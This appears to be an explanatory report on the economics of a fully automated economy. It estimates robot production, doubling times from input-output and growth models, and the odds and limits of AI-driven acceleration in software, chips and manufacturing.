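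Epoch AI's figures suggest that making a million humanoids a year would use twice the world's current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Optimus may use a different mix of reducers, and Tesla makes many of its own parts, so it doesn't have to wait for existing suppliers to expand. But Tesla has to build that capacity from scratch, because a converted car factory doesn't include it.

Tesla also hasn't finished designing the robot. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists three unsolved problems from the October call:

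- **Hands.** The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant wear. Musk noted that human skin heals and a robot's doesn't. An Optimus engineer was also concerned about the reliability of custom gears.
- **Durability.** Tesla has to make sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.
- **AI.** Tesla is still working on the basic design of the AI, and it has no large fleet of robots to collect training data, as it has with its cars.

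Musk expects Tesla to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then begin deliveries to other companies. He told investors not to expect large sales that year. In the meantime, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. That is about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. These robots would greatly increase production figures without replacing any workers.

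Musk's date is almost exactly when Epoch AI's scenario begins. If Tesla or a competitor has a capable robot by then, Fremont could give the expansion a head start, since the line is designed to make five times the 200,000 humanoids a year that Epoch AI assumes for the whole world at that point. If the hands or the AI take another two years, production would reach Epoch AI's 2030 figures in about 2032. Production might then grow faster once it started, because suppliers would have had longer to expand, but only if they built factories before anyone had a robot worth buying in the millions.

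## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

If machines could do all the work, physical output could double every one to two years with today's technology, as long as owners reinvested nearly all of it. If people consumed about half of the output, doubling would more likely take two to three years. Today's economy would first need several years to build up the industries that make machines. All of these estimates assume full automation, so they aren't evidence about whether or when it will happen.

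### One equation

An economy that can manufacture its own workers grows at a rate that depends on three numbers:

growth rate = reinvested share of output ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output − wear

Capital means everything durable that production requires, such as machines, buildings, robots and chips. The equation has no separate term for workers, because robots count as capital. Wear is the share of capital that needs replacing each year.

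*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion and yearly output at about $20 trillion, or $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Suppose 5% of this capital wears out each year. If Americans reinvest a fifth of their output, the equation gives growth of 20% ÷ 3.5 − 5%, or less than 1% a year. Actual growth is faster, mainly because technology improves. If machines did all the work and their owners reinvested all the output, the equation would give almost 24% a year.

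The doubling time at such a rate is 0.69 divided by the rate. At 24%, output doubles in about three years. At 50%, it doubles in 1.4 years rather than two, because new machines help make more machines as soon as they are finished.

Much of the $70 trillion is houses, shops and offices, which a fully automated economy would have little need to duplicate. The doubling time therefore depends heavily on which capital has to double.

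### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought look at manufacturing alone. American manufacturers own roughly $5 trillion of capital and add a little under $3 trillion of value a year, which is what they earn from their products minus what they pay suppliers. They therefore take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (Forethought mistakenly writes "billion" instead of "trillion" for both amounts, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If manufacturers reinvested everything and 7% of the capital wore out each year, the equation would give growth of 43% a year and a doubling time of 1.6 years.

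If methods stay as they are, the doubling time to use is two years. Forethought expects AI direction to bring a two- to fourfold speed-up, which would cut that to between six months and a year.

The mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on would also have to grow. Manufacturing value added excludes what factories buy from these suppliers. If the suppliers need more capital per dollar of output than factories do, the whole system will double more slowly than manufacturing alone would.

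Forethought's other estimate starts from a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, equivalent to 8,000 hours at $30 an hour, it earns back its price in five months. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do a similar calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear. They get a return of 200% a year, so their robot pays for itself in less than six months.

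But a robot needs tools, a building and a power supply to do $240,000 of factory work a year, and a growing number of robots needs more of all of these. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to one or two years. Suppose each robot needs another $140,000 to $380,000 of equipment and buildings. The total investment per robot is then $240,000 to $480,000, which its work repays in one to two years. The high end is close to current practice, since American manufacturers have nearly $400,000 of capital per employee.

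*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the payback time as a conservative guide to growth, because such high profits would attract outside investment and the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings allowed. This holds while robots are a small industry. Once they make up most of the economy, there are no outside investors left, so the steel and other materials for new factories have to come from the automated economy's own output.

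In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The automated economy he describes still takes about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of what it has to copy.

### Following the whole supply chain

Estimating how much capital an economy needs to copy itself requires tracing what each industry buys from the others. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record these purchases. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. The modern tables show, for example, how many dollars of aluminium and electricity go into a dollar of aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

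A made-up economy with two industries shows how von Neumann's method calculates a maximum growth rate from such figures. One industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials.

| | For each machine made per year | For each unit of materials made per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in place | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Materials used up | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each year, 7% of all machines wear out. Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year:

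1. The machine makers use 50 units of materials. Making materials also uses up some materials, so the economy has to produce 55.6 units in total.
2. Making the machines takes 80 machines in place, and making the materials takes 55.6. The economy therefore needs 135.6 machines.
3. About 9.5 of those wear out during the year. Of the 100 new machines, 90.5 are left for expansion.
4. Growth is 90.5 ÷ 135.6, or about 67% a year, which means the economy doubles in just over one year.

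The equation is the same as before, with a reinvested share of 100%, 1.36 machines needed in place for each unit of yearly machine output, and wear of 7%.

The economy reaches 67% growth only with the right balance between its industries. If it split its 135.6 machines evenly, it would make 85 new machines a year and have 19 units of materials left over, and growth would fall to about 55%. Von Neumann's maximum is the rate at which all industries can grow together without surpluses or shortages.

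For hundreds of industries, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces. Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx replaces their worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at the rate g. A computer searches for an x with no negative amounts for which these three uses add up to total output. The g that goes with this x is the maximum growth rate, and it comes from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

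### Binder's estimate

In an August 2026 article, Binder applies this method to the US tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation, detailed in his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries because it needs a matching product and producer for each one. Binder also adds public infrastructure such as roads and water systems, which private companies use but do not own, and two new industries for robots and computing.

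He assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four workers, since it can work day and night. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can do the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second.

The next table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more. "Around the clock" means plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns.

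| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Around the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| New capital takes time to deliver and build | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume roughly half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

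Operating hours strongly affect how fast the economy could double, because a factory that runs twice as long needs half as much equipment for the same output. The cost of robots matters much less. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing would be only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

Delays slow growth more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. When output doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could have contributed to more than two doublings elsewhere. In the two-industry example, a six-month wait between making a machine and using it would cut growth from 67% to 50%.

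For the table, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders buy materials gradually until just before the building opens. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with average waits of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, provided that plants ran around the clock. This supports Binder's claim that delays leave the doubling time under two years. But an average can hide one slow industry, such as chipmaking, that all the others depend on.

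Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using tables with only 45 industries. The coarser tables lower the estimated US growth rate from 0.61 to 0.54 a year, and he thinks a typical rich country would be near 0.6 with better data. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital.

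### How much would people reinvest?

Consumption affects the doubling time more than anything else in the table. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. The doubling times in the last row are longer, both at today's working hours and around the clock, because they also account for delays and more expensive mining and energy.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why anyone would want such growth, since companies today make things because somebody eventually wants to buy them, and nobody needs a new car every other day. Another reader answered that governments could use the output for an arms race or to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader found these scenarios very specific and unlike ordinary economic growth.

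Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. If two countries start out equal and could grow at 80% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. Companies face the same pressure from their rivals. This is a good reason to expect more reinvestment than today, but not nearly 100%. Countries at peace have rarely cut consumption to the minimum to outgrow their neighbours, and voters would probably want some of the much higher living standards they could have immediately. A share of around half seems a more sensible central guess, though it is a political choice that can't be predicted from the tables.

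### Starting from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has too many shops, offices and consumer services, and too few machine builders and metalworks, to grow at that rate. The second part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how long changing the mix would take.

In a simple case, investors divert part of the existing economy's output into a small automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they diverted 13% of GDP, about the share that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, total output would double in roughly five years. If they diverted 0.1%, it would take about 12 years. A large difference in funding has a modest effect because the automated sector grows exponentially, so starting at half the size delays it by only about one doubling time.

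The fuller model covers 71 industries and computes the fastest route from today's economy to the ideal mix without letting living standards fall. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, take the longest of the industries that matter most for growth, because power generation is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utilities to represent the size of the whole economy because everything else needs energy.

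| Utilities output | Today's operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Quadruples | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Reaches eight times today's level | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays and any growth in consumption. If new capital takes six months to come into use and people consume half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with production running around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3. If the delay is a year and people consume 70% of output, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

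Raising the reinvested share above about 70% hardly helps at this stage, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since much of the surplus capital is housing and most of the rest is still in use.

People might notice a shortage of machinery and construction workers before they noticed the growth. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for both, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. More people might even move into factory jobs during the boom.

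By about the fourth year, the model contains 20 million robots. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of how many humanoids factories could make a year by 2030. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the model has only 71 industries and doesn't include gears or sensors as separate products. Precision reducers are part of a much larger category, so the model cannot show a shortage of them.

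In the model, a planner also knows from the first day which industries to expand and by how much. Real investors would make mistakes and wait to see what others did. Binder acknowledges that the economy would not start with mature automated factories, which would add time. But companies would probably have begun building more power stations, robots and machine tools before full automation, which would save some. A first doubling in four to seven years therefore seems more likely than one in two or three.

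### Where the 30% estimate comes from

80,000 Hours reports a more modest result from Epoch AI, which found that a standard growth model would predict 30% growth a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, if companies could make a general-purpose robot for under $10,000.

The original calculation, by Erdil and Besiroglu, is about AI workers and not robots. They use the textbook formula for output from workers and machines, with about 70% of output going to labour, and let the economy buy more of both. Their result is:

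growth rate ≈ 1,262 × reinvested share ÷ (cost per worker in dollars)^0.7

If the economy reinvests 20% of its output, growth can reach 30% only if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. If it reinvests 15%, the limit is about $10,000. The cost covers the computing and electricity needed to do one average person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and the same estimate of the brain's computing power that Binder uses. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the formula would give only about 6% growth at those prices.

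They leave out the cost of robot bodies, which they say is hard to predict. The 80,000 Hours version is therefore a reinterpretation, though a reasonable one if the price includes the robot's computing. It may even be too strict, because a robot that works day and night could replace about four employees, so it could cost $40,000 and still meet the limit of $10,000 per worker.

Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. For example, the formula ignores wear. If workers and machines both lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to reinvest 40% of its output to grow at the same rate. A 30% annual loss isn't extreme for computing hardware, since the cost estimate assumes AI chips last three years.

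Delays also slow growth. Although Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they can safely ignore delays, in their model an average delay of one year would reduce 30% growth to about 24%, and one of a little over three years would reduce it to about 19%.

The biggest problem is how little equipment the AI workers have. In 2019, the United States had about $390,000 of capital for each person employed. In the model's fastest-growing economy, AI workers cost $15,000 each and have only about $6,400 of other capital each. The textbook formula implies that such a worker would still produce almost 30% as much as an American worker does today. That might be true of an AI that writes software, but a robot can't make steel without a steelworks. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as a person has now, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow only about 5.5% a year, even before accounting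 for wear.

Binder's method makes the opposite assumption, that every industry keeps using the same amount of equipment for each unit of output. At today's operating hours, his economy would grow by only about 11% a year if it reinvested a fifth of its output after replacing worn-out capital. It would have to reinvest a little over half to reach 30%. The 30% estimate assumes much less reinvestment than Binder's result, but it also assumes that cheap workers can do much more without machines, so it isn't a cautious version of his result even though it is lower.

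### How well do the assumptions hold?

Full automation matters more than anything else in these calculations. Trammell and Korinek (2025), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review various economic models and find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who forecast slow growth are therefore implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

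Binder's version of full automation requires machines that can do every job in mines, power stations, building sites and factories, including repairs. It doesn't require robot doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because an industrial base can grow without them. Even so, this is a very large assumption, since today's robots still struggle to plug in cables. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The calculation is good evidence against the view that factories and raw materials could never expand so quickly, but it provides no evidence about when robots will be good enough.

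Using 2017 methods probably makes Binder's estimate too low overall. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. If robots made labour cheap and every machine could help build more machines, companies would use more labour to save on equipment. They might also build cheaper buildings that didn't last as long. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tries out such changes. It also lets industries return to methods from US tables as old as 1947 if those would allow faster growth.

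But the 2017 tables are a poor guide to robots and AI. No humanoid industry existed then, so Binder models one as 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. The computing estimate is even less certain, because plausible estimates of the human brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. The tenfold cost increase that Binder tested covers only part of that range. He accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but doesn't expect them to stay that high for long.

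All of these estimates also use averages to predict what the next factory will produce. An average American factory already has customers, suppliers and a good site. A new one might have to settle for a worse site or pay more for electricity, but it might also do better than average because its equipment would be newer. The overall error could go in either direction, but one part of it probably makes growth look too fast. The official figures value capital after subtracting wear. A ten-year-old press may be worth half its original price and still stamp as many parts as it did when new. A new press would cost twice the recorded value of the old one, so a fast-growing economy, in which nearly all the equipment is new, would need more capital for each unit of output than the official figures show.

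Finally, Binder's results are for physical output, not GDP. The tables record dollars, but he uses these as a stand-in for tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu point to a further difficulty. When a country's population doubles, its output can double without anyone getting richer, because there are twice as many people to buy the same things. Robots don't buy things for themselves, so each person would have to consume far more for the robots' output to benefit anyone.

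There is room for rapid growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which he thinks would be possible within about a decade of full automation.

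## Would growth keep speeding up?

Growth in a fully automated economy would probably speed up for a while, because the machines would improve their own technology as well as copy themselves. It would eventually run into limits on energy, materials and how quickly anything can be built. There is much less evidence about how sharply growth would accelerate.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose 1,000 robots, with their factories and mines, build 500 robots a year and never wear out. Their number grows by 50% a year at first. The growth rate after that depends on how many robots can be built each year with twice as many robots, factories and mines.

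| Robots | Built per year if each doubling multiplies output by 1.8 | By 2 | By 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 (50% growth) | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| 2,000 | 900 (45%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1,250 (63%) |
| 4,000 | 1,620 (41%) | 2,000 (50%) | 3,125 (78%) |
| 8,000 | 2,916 (36%) | 4,000 (50%) | 7,813 (98%) |

In algebra, with c as a constant:

robots built per year = c × robots^p

growth rate = c × robots^(p − 1)

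Here p is the number of times output doubles when inputs double once. Growth is steady if p is exactly 1 and accelerates if p is more than 1, which means that doubling inputs more than doubles output.

Copying alone gives p = 1, or constant returns to scale. If doubling the robots also led to designs that let every factory build 10% more robots, output would be multiplied by 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, and growth would accelerate. Scarce materials have the opposite effect. If poorer ore cut output by 5%, the multiple would be 2.09, which is still enough for growth to accelerate. A 10% cut would lower it to 1.98, below the 2 needed to keep growth steady.

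Research on AI software faces a harder test, because copying a researcher doesn't copy a discovery, and people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate how well research pays off:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles three times while research inputs double twice, r is 1.5. With a fixed number of chips, AI progress would speed up if r were above 1 and keep slowing down if r were below 1.

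### What more chips do for AI

A developer with more chips can train better models, run more copies of them, and test more research ideas. Forethought compares extra chips with better algorithms using "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the number of chips counts the same as improving the software so that it does the same work with half as many.

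Improving AI noticeably takes a lot of effective compute. Forethought's figures imply that a jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires roughly a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. When Forethought published the estimate in March 2025, effective compute was doubling about every three months, a pace that would produce such a jump every two and a half years. If algorithms did not improve and the number of chips doubled once a year, the same jump would take a decade.

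A chip production loop at the speeds Binder calculates would therefore be slower than recent AI progress. It would mainly help by supplying chips to run many more copies of each model, and by keeping AI improving if the gains from software ran out.

Recent AI gains have come largely from algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), using the company's internal data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train.

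Kaplan also compares models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, before they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at prediction, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. But practising tasks also uses chips, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing.

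A company can also spend heavily on computing while keeping its training runs small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that computing serves customers, but researchers use much of it for experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

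Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of computing power. Davidson gives the made-up example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers the technique and then buys more chips, part of the later gain comes from the chips, and r looks higher than it is. In another of Davidson's examples, a company thinks a year of research made its algorithms 3.3 times as efficient, but with the previous year's computing power they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

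Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing grows little in that time. But a small error could matter. Forethought's central estimate of r, after various adjustments, is 1.2. A correction as large as the one in the yearly example would reduce it to about 0.9, below the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle this.

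Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with a model in which investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress. Their model rules out an explosion from software alone. If they are right, the supply of chips matters more than a comparison of training runs suggests, because slower growth in computing would also slow algorithmic progress.

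### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Google and Anthropic give different answers for 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The model scored above the previous trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more computing and organisational investment.

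A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI can do a lot of useful work without changing the overall pace. The October report deserves more weight because it addressed the pace directly.

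Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR (AP, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and Karthik Tadepalli gives that computing part of the credit. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

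software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under this formula, quadrupling labour on the same chips would make progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling computing with the same labour would make it 1.9 times as fast. Progress would be four times as fast only if both quadrupled. The exponents are rough, but the formula shows why AI researchers would want more chips even if their own labour were free.

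Whether AI progress has accelerated also depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. One good invention can raise the rate of progress without making it rise again the next year. METR estimates that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in their measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

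AI is therefore probably already helping to build better AI, at least at Anthropic, but this loop needs a rapidly growing supply of chips. One doubling in speed at one company, based on evidence outsiders can't see, doesn't establish that r is above 1.

### Forethought's odds and limits

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds for each of the three loops on its own. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds odds for combinations and estimates how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

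| Loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 12 or 13 tenfold increases |
| Chip technology | About 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | About 80% | 5, or 14 with all the Sun's energy |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | 18 |
| All three | About 90% | 23, or 32 with all the Sun's energy |

The odds assume that AI and robots can do all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Forethought notes that the real-world chance of acceleration is lower.

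The evidence behind the odds differs from loop to loop. For software, Epoch AI's estimates across several areas range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research inputs. Forethought estimates 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so even odds seem about right. For chip technology, historical returns are much higher, at about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. But that research included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first add only the thinking.

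Chip production gets the highest odds because copying factories is already enough to reach the threshold where growth speeds up, and any improvement in robot technology pushes it past that point. The main natural obstacle is that raw materials could become harder and harder to extract. Forethought answers that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. That is a good argument for the first few doublings, but past innovators usually had decades to find a substitute.

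These odds are judgements that nobody can check against past cases, but they seem reasonable for the narrow question they address. An 80% chance that chip production would accelerate doesn't mean an 80% chance of explosive growth, because even a very slow increase in the growth rate would count as acceleration.

The room for growth is also uncertain, especially for software. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10^24. Closing that gap would take five tenfold increases in efficiency, and Forethought guesses that about seven more are possible beyond the human brain. Leading Claude models already take less than a thousandth of 10^29 calculations to train. If AI reached the top human level with 10^26, only two of the five increases would be left.

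Chip technology could improve about a hundredfold with current approaches. A further 10,000-fold improvement would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit of information. Energy also limits chip production. Forethought thinks energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much production, or between 16 and 17 doublings. Going further would require solar power from space.

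### How quickly do machines get easier to make?

The growth rate doubles each time robots and the rest of their industry become twice as easy to make, so Forethought looks for evidence in experience curves, which show how costs fall as production grows. Its table lists how many times production has to double for the cost to halve.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
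| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

From these figures, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The estimate for the whole economy is three doublings, which corresponds to costs falling by about 21% per doubling. That is close to the 20% that Todd assumed for humanoids, based on solar power.

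The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Several industries needed up to ten doublings, which is outside Forethought's range. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which tracked research effort, not production. The 0.2 for chips, for example, means that computing per dollar doubled five times for each doubling of hardware research. Three doublings is therefore a fair guess for robots only if research effort grows as fast as the number of robots. AI could make that happen, but it is an extra assumption.

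Cheaper robots alone would barely change the growth rate, because robot manufacturing is a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction and machinery together make up more than a third of it. Builders and machine makers have already produced far more than humanoid makers have, so they will take longer to double their experience. Growth would accelerate quickly only if AI also found better ways to make buildings, machine tools and power stations. Three to five doublings, or somewhat more, therefore seems more likely than one.

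### Adding up the doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes one year, as in Forethought's starting estimate, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years in all, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months.

| Doublings completed | Size compared with the start | Time per doubling in this group | Years passed |
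|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8x | 12 months | 3 |
| 6 | 64x | 6 months | 4.5 |
| 9 | 512x | 3 months | 5.25 |
| 12 | 4,096x | 6.5 weeks | 5.63 |
| 15 | 32,768x | 3.3 weeks | 5.81 |
| 18 | 262,144x | 11 days | 5.91 |

The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years. Each term is half the one before, so the sum approaches six years but never passes it. Mathematically, the economy would become infinitely large at the end of year six.

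That date depends heavily on the assumptions. The total time is always twice what the first group takes, so it would be two years with one doubling per group, ten years with five, and 20 years with ten. If people consumed half of output and the first doubling took two and a half years, three doublings per group would take 15 years in total. These times also exclude any time the automated economy needs to reach the right mix of industries.

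Nothing physical can become infinite, so the doublings must eventually stop. Under Forethought's estimate for chip production, Earth's energy would run short between the 16th and 17th doublings, about seven weeks before the end of year six. Growth might slow before then, as land and materials became harder to find.

Construction times would slow growth even earlier. In the table, machines are 16 times as easy to make after 12 doublings, and their number doubles about every three weeks. But if each new machine still had to wait six months before starting work, the doubling time would be about three months. Growth could keep accelerating as in the table only if every delay shrank as machines became easier to make. Such delays set the minimum generation time that Ord describes, and they occur in concrete work, chemical processes and chipmaking.

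The first few rows are therefore the most useful part of the calculation. An eightfold expansion in three years, followed by another in a year and a half, would be far outside historical experience without coming near the physical limits.

### Fruit flies and rats

Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest rate at which robots could double in number. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and respond to what they sense. Bacteria can double in hours, but Forethought excludes them as too simple to build a modern economy. It concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

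In the six-year sum, machines double as fast as rats do after about nine doublings, when the economy is some 500 times its original size. Reaching a doubling time of three days would take 21 doublings, a two-millionfold expansion, which is well beyond the energy limit for chip production on Earth. In Forethought's more optimistic calculation, robots reach a doubling time of less than a day before the planet is full. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, cutting it from a year to a day requires growth of about 50 million times. A small robot industry might be able to grow that much, but the whole physical economy couldn't.

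The comparison proves that the laws of physics allow complex things with brains to multiply quickly, but it is a poor guide to factories. Animals don't have to smelt steel or etch chips to reproduce. A rat eats food that other living things have already made, much like von Neumann's machine on a lake of ready-made parts. Some algae build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals within a day, but they are even simpler than flies.

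Forethought answers that replicators could first multiply and then switch to building more complicated machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. It also expects a final stage of nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things, because small objects are generally faster to make. Nobody has built such machines, so doubling times of days depend on a new technology as well as better robots.

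### What economic models add

Economists have studied the same condition for the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review starts from a standard theory in which more workers also produce more ideas. Doubling workers and machines doubles output, and the extra ideas raise it further, an effect called increasing returns to scale. Growth would then accelerate if companies could turn the extra output into AI workers.

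The figure for the whole economy in Forethought's table shows how strong the loop might be. If research effort has to double three times to double productivity, then doubling workers, machines and researchers multiplies output by 2 × 2^(1/3), or about 2.5. The fast column in the first table shows this case. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible with AI that can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence isn't warranted.

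Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) turns this kind of argument into a simulation. In the model, investors decide how much output to spend on chips. More chips and better algorithms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. Expanding very quickly costs extra, so investment can't jump suddenly. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth changes. The results depend heavily on how much computing it takes to automate each further task, and nobody has measured this for most physical work.

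Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues prove that growth accelerates if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if each is weak on its own.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of AI research capacity improves software enough to add another 0.8 of a doubling. With a fixed number of chips, progress would fizzle out. But if better AI also earned enough money to buy chips that added another 0.3, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. So a software feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion on its own could still contribute to one once robots build fabs.

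In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. (The sum above also gives six years, but this is a coincidence.) The paper describes the simulation as simple and bases it on trends in AI progress. It finds that even if some tasks remained bottlenecks, the result would not change as long as automation advanced fast enough. The date is best read as the point at which the model stops being useful. The condition is the more durable result, because researchers can use it to decide which quantities to measure.

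### Does history show accelerating growth?

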